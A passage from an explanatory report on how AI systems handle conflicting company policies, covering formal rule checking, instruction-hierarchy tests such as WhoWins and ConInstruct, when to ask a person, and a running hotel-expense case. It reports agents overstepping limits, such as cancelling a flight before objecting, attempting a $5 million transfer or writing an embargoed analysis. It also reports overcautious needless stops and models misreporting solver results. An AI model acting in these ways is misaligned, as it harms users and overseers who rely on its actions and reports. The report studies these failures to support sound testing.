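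Giving GPT-4.1 the rewritten rule alongside the original guideline, without a solver, raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly half of the total gain. A company that isn't ready to build a rule engine can still benefit from stating its policies more precisely.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a policy into small questions for cheap models, joined by ordinary program code that can count, repeat checks and skip irrelevant questions. A stronger model, rather than a solver, looks for cases where the program departs from the policy. The method therefore works for policies that no solver can handle, but it offers no formal guarantee. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each action an agent proposes against a formal policy before the agent carries it out. Its guarantee holds only if people have reviewed the formal policy and the system receives correct facts.

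### When to learn a policy and when to reason

A company could also train a model on its policies so that the model decides without working through the rules. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared these learned decisions with "reasoned" ones, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before deciding but doesn't run a rule engine.

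The researchers used one Korean AI model for business, with 27 billion parameters. For each request, it had to choose one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, use one tool, use several tools, pass the case to a person, or refuse.

On 2,800 cases like those in its training, the model was right 94.1% of the time when it decided at once and 93.5% when it reasoned first. Deciding at once typically took under a tenth of a second, and reasoning first took about nine seconds. After a restart, the model changed 0.3% of its decisions when it decided at once and 3% when it reasoned first.

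For unfamiliar policies, the researchers first asked two commercial models to label the correct actions, but the models agreed too rarely. They then wrote a hidden rule program that checks the possible actions in a fixed order and picks the first whose conditions hold. Other models turned the underlying facts into policies and requests without seeing the answers. On the resulting 300 cases, accuracy was 70.7% without reasoning and 88.0% with it. The gap was wider on 30 pairs of cases that differed in one decisive condition, where the model got both cases right in 36.7% of pairs without reasoning and 80.0% with it.

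Extra training on such pairs improved results on two of the three distinctions it covered, by 17.5 and 20 percentage points. It brought no clear gain on a distinction left out of the training, between refusing a request and passing it to a person. When the model reasoned only on the cases it was unsure about, which were half of them, it scored 85.7%. This was lower than its score when reasoning on every case, because the model was often confident but wrong about new policies.

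The study covers one model and invented policies, so the percentages may not hold for other models or real policies. Still, it supports using learned decisions for stable, high-volume rules and reasoning for new or recently changed ones. A model trained on version 3 of a policy may keep applying it after version 4 takes effect, a risk the study didn't test.

### Limits

The most common problem is mistranslation. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models from 2024 and 2025 translate part of an Australian telecoms code into formal logic. The best attempts fully reproduced 69% of the rules that experts had written. One translation included the exceptions that let a company close a complaint but left out the general ban on closing it.

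Experts also encode the same text differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same copyright provisions, and only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. When the coders agreed on terms beforehand, between 26% and 53% matched. Every encoding is an interpretation, so the policy owner should approve it as they would a change of wording.

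A model may also misreport what the logic proves. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), five models translated contract clauses into formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it judged its own formulas, compared with 74.5% when a solver ran them. But all five models sometimes contradicted the solver without doing the formal reasoning. A company should therefore run the solver itself and keep its output. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks the translation by comparing a model's formula with readings derived from the sentence, and abstains when it can't reach a verdict.

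Terms such as "reasonable" and "necessary" are difficult for a different reason. Someone has to decide whether the term applies in each case before a solver can use it. Replacing "reasonable" with a fixed amount makes the calculation easy but changes the policy.

Formal rules also need upkeep. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a common weakness of existing systems is that experts must list and maintain the rules by hand. Each policy now exists as both text and code, and the two can become inconsistent. *How Argumentation Theory Can Be Used in Automating Reasoning about Conflicts* recommends matching each section of the rules to one section of code, so that amending a section requires changing only the matching code. The company should also declare that the text prevails if the text and code differ.

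Finally, priorities have to come from outside the logic, which only applies them. A programmer who adds b > c just to make the software produce an answer has made a policy decision without authority. The system should therefore record the document or person each priority comes from.

### The hotel claim

If the booking date decides which version governs, version 3 (document A) applies instead of version 4. Its $250 cap then defeats the addendum's $320 in the same way, and the company pays $500.

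The rules also conflict over which version of the policy applies. One rule goes by the booking date and the other by the date of the stay, and neither has priority. The AI can give priority to the booking-date rule, but it should label this as its own assumption until the finance director confirms it.

The logic also can't add the remaining $80 under California law until someone establishes whether the $290 room was necessary.

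## Testing what language models do with conflicting instructions

A company that doesn't turn its rules into formal logic relies on a language model to notice conflicts and choose the right rule. Developers publish how their models should handle conflicting instructions, but in experiments the order of the instructions often determines the answer, and models rarely mention the conflict. A company should test its own AI on conflicts for which it already knows the right answer.

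### What developers publish

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of sources fundamentally unchanged. The new edition has more on following the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible readings and ask for clarification where necessary.

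OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy in the Model Spec and every instruction the model receives has an authority level. A company does much the same when it records each document's authority level in its register.

*On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a 2025 edition, interprets the spec to mean that when two instructions at the same level conflict, an explicit one overrides an implicit one, and the later one is preferred only if that doesn't settle the conflict. The first rule doesn't help with two written policies, because both are explicit.

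*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how its Claude models should behave. *Claude's new constitution* names Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users as the three "principals" Claude should help. Anthropic wants Claude to put the company's specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but those guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. In terms of the legal maxims, a specific rule prevails over a general one, but a higher document limits both.

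Both documents leave a lot to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals. The Model Spec and the constitution therefore show what the developers are aiming for, but an organization still has to find out what its AI does.

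### The WhoWins experiments

Earlier tests found that models often fail to prioritize system messages over user messages, but most of those tests couldn't show why. A system message usually comes first, carries the system role and reads like a policy, so any of these features could explain the result. Laddha and colleagues built a test called WhoWins to separate the effects of position, role and label.

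WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with a short task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, the model must write data for a website, and five sources each specify a different style for the field names, such as "snake_case" or "camelCase". The sources are an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and the model's own saved note. WhoWins keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model. Ordinary program code checks which instruction the reply followed.

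The tests covered 14 open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode both on and off, bringing the total to 26 configurations. The tests produced 1,887,356 scored replies. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

Models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when the lines were in separate messages. So software can change a model's answer just by joining two passages into one message.

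The operator's policy did poorly in most models, even though it was in the system or developer message, which should outrank the others:

| Model family | Operator's policy, sent first, beats a later instruction | Later of two other instructions wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% | 69% to 89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% | 60% to 81% |
| gpt-oss | 63% to 76% | 51% to 58% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages, which probably explains part of its advantage, though the families also differ in other ways. The table overstates how well gpt-oss did because it leaves out replies in which the model took no action, as sometimes happened. With those replies included, the larger gpt-oss model followed the policy only 51% of the time.

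In the test of roles, when tasks required calling a tool or writing a file, a policy sent first surprisingly won less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was labeled text in a user message. This happened in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The role itself may not be the cause, because the chat software also puts tool descriptions next to the system message, and the drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, which had no task tools. Still, a developer can't assume that putting a policy in the system prompt protects it.

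When the models chose between two conflicting instructions, they flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of replies in any configuration.

### What this means for policies in one prompt

When two conflicting instructions shared the system message in WhoWins, models followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. So if a developer pastes a travel policy and a security policy into one system prompt, and they conflict over hotel Wi-Fi, the AI would probably follow whichever came first, without telling the employee about the other.

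Retrieval may have the same problem. If a search tool returns several passages in one message, with the most similar first, their similarity to the question could decide which one the model follows, even though nobody chose that rule. WhoWins didn't test two passages inside one search result, so this is only a reasonable suspicion.

Developers can't reliably exploit the effect by always putting the stronger policy in the best position, because that position varies. On Qwen 3, moving the operator's policy after the competing instruction raised its success rate by 20 to 48 points, but the model still followed it most of the time in only three of ten configurations. Favoring later messages would also help an attacker who plants an instruction in one of them. Removing the overridden rule before the text reaches the model is safer, as it is with outdated versions.

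The exact percentages may not apply to a company's AI. WhoWins did not include the strongest closed models, such as the current Claude and GPT models, and most of its instructions were a single line. When the researchers placed 50 scenarios inside realistic text, including operator prompts of about 200 words, the policy's success on gpt-oss fell by 15 to 30 points. On Qwen it rose in some configurations and fell in others.

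### Declaring ranks in the prompt

A company could also state its order of precedence in the prompt and let the model apply it. ManyIH, a 2026 test that Laddha and colleagues describe, does this with tags that declare up to twelve ranks. Some of the 13 models tested became more accurate with more reasoning effort.

WhoWins includes a simpler version in which each of two conflicting instructions carries a priority from 1 to 6, and the system or developer message states that the lower number wins. The smallest models did little better than guessing. Reasoning helped most of the Qwen models, and Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed the rule in 98.5% of the replies that chose one of the two instructions. If replies that followed neither instruction count as failures, its score falls to 87.1%. No configuration reached 95% on this stricter measure.

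At that rate, an AI that handles 1,000 such conflicts would get about 130 wrong, which is another reason to have software compare the documents' levels.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

A model may fail to mention a conflict because it didn't detect it, or because it detected it and carried on anyway. He, Zhang and colleagues tested detection and reporting separately in *ConInstruct* (2025). They wrote 100 tasks, such as an email asking for a product demonstration, and added requirements on content, length and style, then further requirements that contradicted these. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

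The best models did well when the researchers asked them directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3. Conflicts between requirements of different kinds were generally harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 92.7 when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two length limits, and 74.6 when they were of different kinds.

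Even models that can detect conflicts often didn't report them when the researchers simply gave them the tasks. With one or two conflicts in an instruction, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

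An instruction to look for conflicts and ask about them changed this, but it also caused false alarms:

| Model | Asks about a real conflict, without the instruction | Asks about a real conflict, with it | Asks when there is no conflict, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

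Suppose 50 of 1,000 employee questions involve a conflict. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates, the AI would ask about the conflict in 42 of those 50 cases, but it would also ask needless questions in 209 of the other 950. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A company can run the check for conflicts as a separate step and send the results to the policy owner, so that a false alarm doesn't delay the employee's answer.

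ConInstruct found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting instructions in a single message, while WhoWins found a strong advantage for the first. They tested different models, but the position of the task may also matter. In ConInstruct, the task usually came first, so a requirement added at the end could look like a correction. In the WhoWins test of single messages, both instructions came before the task. WhoWins also found that when the instructions were in separate messages, Qwen 3 followed the later one less often if both came before the task, which fits this explanation. A company can't rely on either pattern, so it should test both orders.

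### A test with planted conflicts

Any organization can run a small version of these experiments on its own policies:

1. Choose about 20 pairs of conflicting rules. Have the policy owners write down the right answer to each before the test starts. For some pairs, the right answer should be to ask a person.
2. Add some questions that involve no conflict, to count false alarms.
3. Give the AI each rule alone first. If it can't apply a rule without competition, a later failure doesn't show much about conflicts.
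4. Give it both rules, then swap their order without changing the wording. Next, vary the labels, for example by adding or removing a line with the document's status and dates. In one version, put "approved" on the losing rule, because a label of authority can persuade a model to accept a wrong answer.
5. Run each version at least three times. Results vary so much that even a forecast from the observed win rates in WhoWins named the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies.
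6. Score whether the answer is right separately from whether the AI mentions the conflict.

Software can check answers that are amounts or dates. A company can use a second model to check whether a reply mentions a conflict, and have a person review a sample. In ConInstruct, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels on 98% of 400 replies. WhoWins used fixed keywords instead, which are cheaper but may miss unusual wording.

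The company should run the test through the search system its employees use and record the passages it returns. Otherwise, the company can't tell whether the AI ignored a rule or never received it.

The score sheet below is for 20 conflicts in two orders, with and without status labels, and three runs of each. That makes 240 answers, or 60 per row. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Order and labels | Right, flagged | Right, silent | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, silent | Share right |
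|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevailing rule first, no labels | 6 | 42 | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| Prevailing rule second, no labels | 5 | 16 | 4 | 35 | 35% |
| Prevailing rule first, labels | 11 | 43 | 1 | 5 | 90% |
| Prevailing rule second, labels | 12 | 33 | 2 | 13 | 75% |

A company that tested only the first row would think its AI was right 80% of the time. Swapping the order cuts its accuracy to 35%, so the AI was mostly following position. Labels shrink the gap between the two orders from 45 points to 15, which makes them worth keeping, but they don't eliminate the effect of order.

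Wrong answers given without a warning matter most because nobody has a reason to check them. Here the AI gave 72 wrong answers and flagged only nine of them, so the company can't rely on warnings to catch mistakes. If the AI also flagged three of 60 answers to questions without a conflict, its false-alarm rate would be 5%, low enough that its few warnings would be worth reading.

Three runs of the same conflict aren't three independent tests, so the company should also count how many of the 20 conflicts got a different answer when the order changed. It should decide in advance how many silent errors it will accept, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the way the software delivers passages.

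### The hotel claim

Versions 3 and 4 of the expense policy (documents A and B) would make a good planted conflict. The tester gives the AI the facts of the claim and both versions, then repeats the test with the versions in the opposite order. If the AI pays $500 when A comes first and $440 when B does, it is following the order of the documents instead of their dates.

The tester can't yet score either amount as right, because the finance director hasn't confirmed that the booking date decides which version governs. Until then, the tester can check whether the AI gives the same answer in both orders and whether it mentions the missing transitional clause. The tester can also add the sales addendum (document C) under the heading "official limit". C still has no approval on file, so the new heading shouldn't change the payment.

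## Deciding when to ask a person

After an AI has checked authority, versions, conflicts, the law and gaps, some questions may still be open. Two readings may be equally reasonable, or a logic program may leave a conclusion undecided. The AI can then act on its best guess or ask someone. Asking takes people's time and delays the case, so the AI needs a way to judge when asking is worthwhile.

### What a question is worth

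An AI should ask when the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of asking and waiting:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the AI's own answer is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of asking, including any delay. Asking is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than c / L.

In the hotel claim, the possible payments range from $440 to $580, so a wrong answer could cost the company or the salesperson up to $140. If the question takes $15 of an approver's time, asking pays once the chance of error passes about 11%:

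15 / 140 ≈ 0.11

If the ruling would settle 40 similar claims, the threshold falls to about 0.3%:

15 / (40 × 140) ≈ 0.003

An AI should therefore look for similar cases before it decides that a question is too small to ask.

The formula assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person is wrong with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when p exceeds q + c / L. With an approver who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold for a single claim rises from 11% to about 21%. It stays above 10% even for 40 claims, because a wrong answer would affect all of them. This correction matters most when a person is checking facts. It matters less when a policy owner rules on what an unclear policy means, because the ruling usually determines the right answer.

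### Estimating the chance of error

A model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of error. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated their confidence.

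On the half of the cases that the researchers kept for final testing, 34% of the systems' "no" verdicts were wrong. The systems were on average 89% confident in those verdicts, which implies an error rate of 11%, right at the threshold for a single hotel claim.

Stated confidence can still help choose which cases a person should review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the AI and a reviewer together to reach at least 76%, a person would have needed to review the least confident 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the researchers did not measure.

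A company can set its own threshold the same way, by choosing a confidence cutoff on half of its past cases and testing it on the other half. It should leave a safety margin by aiming above its target. When the researchers aimed five percentage points above theirs, 95% of the cutoffs met the target on new cases, compared with 46% without the margin.

### Why "indeterminate" doesn't mean "needs review"

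The medical audits allowed two kinds of "indeterminate" verdict, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. One of these was the correct answer in 150 of the 750 cases, so a system that finds no answer in the record may be right. Whether a person should review its verdict is a separate decision, which depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong.

The same distinction applies to policies. Suppose an auditor asks whether a dinner in 2019 was within the limit, but the receipt is lost. "Impossible to determine" may be the final answer, and the policy owner couldn't improve on it. But an AI may answer "yes, the policy covers this" based on a doubtful reading that someone should check.

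This distinction is one of definition, and ignoring it did not create extra work in the study. When the researchers sent every indeterminate verdict to review, the average review load was 48.9%, compared with 53.0% when they used confidence alone. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time and definite ones 75.7%, so an indeterminate verdict was a useful warning. These results might not hold for a company's policies. An AI should record its finding and its reason for asking in separate fields, so that the company can check whether they do.

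### What the sum leaves out

An AI should ask a person before taking an irreversible step that depends on an unsettled point, even if it is fairly sure of the answer. The cost rule doesn't cover this case well because it treats every loss as recoverable. Suppose a privacy policy and a records policy disagree about whether to delete a file. Keeping the file for another day usually does almost no harm, but nobody can reverse the deletion.

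Legal exposure can also be much larger than the amount in one claim. If a lawyer's opinion costs $300, asking about a $140 claim would never be worthwhile under the rule, because the chance of error would have to exceed 200%. But if the company has underpaid all its California staff for the same reason, that one claim is evidence of a much larger liability.

The rule can also be unfair to claimants. If an AI asked a person only about large amounts, executives on expensive trips would get a considered decision, while the AI would guess at everyone else's claims. Two colleagues with identical bookings could receive different payments because only one of their claims reached a person. It is fairer to hold the disputed part of all similar claims until a person makes one ruling that covers them all.

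Some decisions aren't the AI's to make, however sure it is. Even if it is 99% certain that the finance director would approve an exception, that is only a prediction, and it still needs the director's approval.

### When to ask and when to decide

Some situations should always lead to a question, whatever the sum suggests:

- The next step is irreversible and depends on the open question.
- The case needs an approval, exception or payment beyond the AI's authority.
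- It is arguable whether the act is legal, in which case the question goes to counsel.
- Two rules conflict, and no ranking, maxim or earlier ruling settles which prevails.
- Authoritative records disagree about a decisive fact, such as which version is in force.
- A required check is unavailable, for example because the approval system is down.
- Someone could lose a job or an earned benefit under a disputed reading.
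- Following the rule would endanger someone or defeat the rule's purpose.

An AI can settle many other conflicts alone:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Only one of the texts binds | An approved policy and a draft give different limits |
| Only one version was in force | Both the booking and the stay came before the change |
| People can follow both rules | One rule requires a receipt and the other a manager's approval |
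| A declared ranking decides | A team guide contradicts a group policy |
| An earlier ruling covers the same facts | The policy owner settled an identical claim last month |
| Every reading gives the same result | A $200 room is below both hotel caps |

An AI doesn't need to resolve a conflict that doesn't affect the case. It should still report the conflict, because the next case may depend on it. A declared ranking of the documents can also remove the duty to ask, as it did for the contractor in *Hensel Phelps*.

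The cost rule is for the cases in between, where the AI has authority to decide and can correct a mistake later.

### Whom to ask

The AI should ask the user for facts, the policy owner for rulings and counsel for legal advice. An employee may know what happened on a trip but can't decide what the policy means. An employee who is claiming money also stands to gain from the answer, so the AI may need evidence as well as the employee's account.

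An AI should usually ask for facts before it asks someone to decide which policy prevails, because the facts may make that decision unnecessary. Suppose an employee claims $90 for dinner, and two policies set limits of $50 and $60 per person. If the employee explains that the bill was for two people, the claim is $45 per person, which is within both limits.

Policy owners can settle what an unclear rule means, which of their rules prevails and whether to grant an exception. If part of the question is legal, the AI should ask counsel about that part separately. For example, the finance director can decide which hotel cap applies, while counsel advises on whether California law requires a higher reimbursement.

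### Writing the question

A good question gives the person everything needed to decide without repeating the AI's research. The AI might send this to the finance director:

> Which hotel cap applies when an employee books under version 3 of the expense policy but stays under version 4? Version 3 capped hotels at $250 a night until 30 September 2026. Version 4 lowered the cap to $220 from 1 October and has no transitional clause. On 20 September, a salesperson booked a non-refundable room for two nights at a trade fair that began on 6 October. We owe $500 under version 3 and $440 under version 4. The same question affects forty claims, including this one. I suggest using version 3 because the salesperson could no longer avoid the cost when the new cap took effect. The main argument for version 4 is that the cap applies to each night of the stay. I have paid $500 for now. Please reply by Friday.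 If you are away, I will ask your deputy.

If the AI only asked "Is this claim OK?", the director would have to find the documents or trust the AI. Including the argument for the other side makes it easier for the director to disagree with the AI's suggestion.

An interim step is safe if the company can accept it whatever the answer is. Here, paying $500 risks an overpayment of $60. If the AI has no authority to take that risk, it should pay $440, which both versions allow, and hold the remaining $60.

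The AI should ask separately whether the director approved the sales addendum. The director may be able to answer that right away but need more time to decide between the versions.

### Whether AI agents stop when they should

In tests, AI agents often carry on when they should stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 263 pairs of tasks for *AGENTABSTAIN*, set in 42 simulated environments with tools for jobs such as sending emails, deleting files and transferring money. Each pair has one version of a task in which the agent has everything it needs and should act, and another with one change that should make it refuse or ask for clarification.

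The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random would average at most 25%.

Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act but only 59.1% of those in which they should stop.

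Two of the test's eight categories are especially relevant to policy work:

| Category | Average paired accuracy | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting constraints | 33% | Claude Opus 4.7, 68.6% | GPT-4o, 14.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | 28% | Claude Opus 4.7, 40.0% | GPT-5.1, 15.4% |
| All eight categories | 45.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.5% | GPT-4o, 33.0% |

"Conflicting constraints" means a logically impossible request, such as a trip to Paris on a flight that leaves from Paris. The category doesn't include clashes between two policies, so results from it are only indirect evidence of how agents would handle those clashes.

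The tasks with conflicting evidence more closely resemble an organization's problems with versions. In one task, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document. The file's own data gives the version as 2024, but the registry lists 2025. The agent should report the discrepancy and ask, but most models tended to continue without asking in cases like this.

When agents should have stopped, they did so correctly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead without objecting, and in 17.8% they held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask, which could leave the user unaware of the problem. In the remaining 2.6% they acted first and objected afterwards. For example, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. On tasks that changed something, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acted before objecting more often, in 10.1% and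 8.6% of runs.

In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of agents' failures came after a tool had returned the crucial information. GPT-5.4, for instance, noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote the requested analysis anyway.

In another task, three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account. The transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the AI's judgment alone to prevent irreversible actions. Software can block these actions until the required checks are complete or a person has given approval.

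This test didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which may do better. However, among the models tested, newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping. The test also uses a general standard of sensible behavior. Liu and colleagues leave tests based on an organization's own approval rules to future work.

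### Too many questions

An AI can also ask too often. Liu and colleagues gave three models a strict instruction to check each request for problems, and to refuse or ask if they found any:

| Model | Paired accuracy, without instruction | Paired accuracy, with it | Needless stops, without it | Needless stops, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 63% | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 58% | 8% | 10% |
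| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 51% | 19% | 41% |

The instruction helped the two models that had rarely stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the instruction it stopped in 41% of the tasks it should have completed. Before adding such an instruction, a company should measure how often its own model stops unnecessarily and how often it fails to stop when it should.

Too many questions can also make the answers worse. A manager who gets 60 requests a day may start approving the AI's suggestions without reading them. The records would then show these approvals as human decisions, even though nobody had considered them. Chatrath and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers can rely too heavily on AI, and that mandatory review gives false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

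Less accurate reviewers also increase the workload. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases that needed review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Each review improved reliability less, so more reviews were needed to reach the same target.

A company can look for rubber-stamping by tracking how long approvers take and how often they change the AI's suggestion. It can also tell approvers that it will occasionally include a test case with a wrong suggestion, then count how many they catch. If they miss many, asking them fewer, better questions will probably help more than adding another approval step.

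To limit delays, the AI can combine similar questions, continue with the undisputed parts of a case and name a deputy for each approver. It should never treat silence as approval. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for recording work that people and AI share, which treats "I should not decide this" as a different event from silence or a timeout. The distinction is just as useful for approvers, because one who declines to decide may be the wrong person to ask, while one who hasn't replied may be away.

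### Turning rulings into policy

A person's ruling is more useful if the AI can apply it to later cases. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that organizes university seminars under written rules. In the paper's example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, which no rule covers. The system asks the organizer, who replies, "Zoom is allowed." It then drafts an answer to the speaker and adds a rule, so it can handle the next Zoom request without asking.

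The system was better at spotting uncovered cases when its prompt included the existing rules. On 100 test scenarios, it correctly judged whether to ask 93% of the time with the rules and some examples, 88% with only the examples, and 79% with neither. It had more trouble selecting the rules relevant to a situation, with a best F1 score of 0.70. An AI may therefore not find a stored ruling when a similar case comes up.

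Ten people tried the system in simulations over two days, and two organizers used it for three real events. The ten participants became more comfortable letting it send routine emails without their approval, but their comfort with letting it send requests for clarification barely changed. One participant explained that these requests usually fall outside the plan or the policies.

The study was small, and the organizers both made the rules and answered the questions. In a company, the person who answers may be a manager with authority over only one case. The policy owner should confirm that answer before the AI applies it to other cases.

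The AI also has to establish which cases a ruling covers. "Zoom is allowed" could apply to one speaker, one seminar series or every event. The AI should propose an exact rule for the owner to confirm. It should also record who made the ruling, when, on what facts and under which version of the policy. When a new version takes effect, the owner should decide whether the ruling still applies.

The reason for a decision matters too. Shahid and colleagues describe a reviewer who changes a customer's credit amount and records the change as a goodwill adjustment. An AI that saved only the new amount might offer it to the next customer as if the policy required it. Under their draft standard, each human correction is therefore recorded with its reason.

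A collection of rulings shouldn't become a second policy that employees can't see. The AI should regularly send the policy owner the rulings it uses most, each with a draft sentence that would settle the point in the policy. Once a new sentence is in force, the AI can stop using the ruling it replaces.

### The hotel claim

Paying $500 now reduces the largest possible error from $140 to $80, so for this claim alone, asking would be worth the cost only if the chance of error were above about 19%. But the AI should still ask the finance director, because the ruling would settle 40 claims and only the director can confirm whether the sales addendum has the required approval.

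The AI should first ask the salesperson for the facts that counsel needs to advise on the remaining $80. If the director chooses the booking date, the AI should apply that ruling to the other 39 claims and draft the missing transitional clause for the director to adopt.
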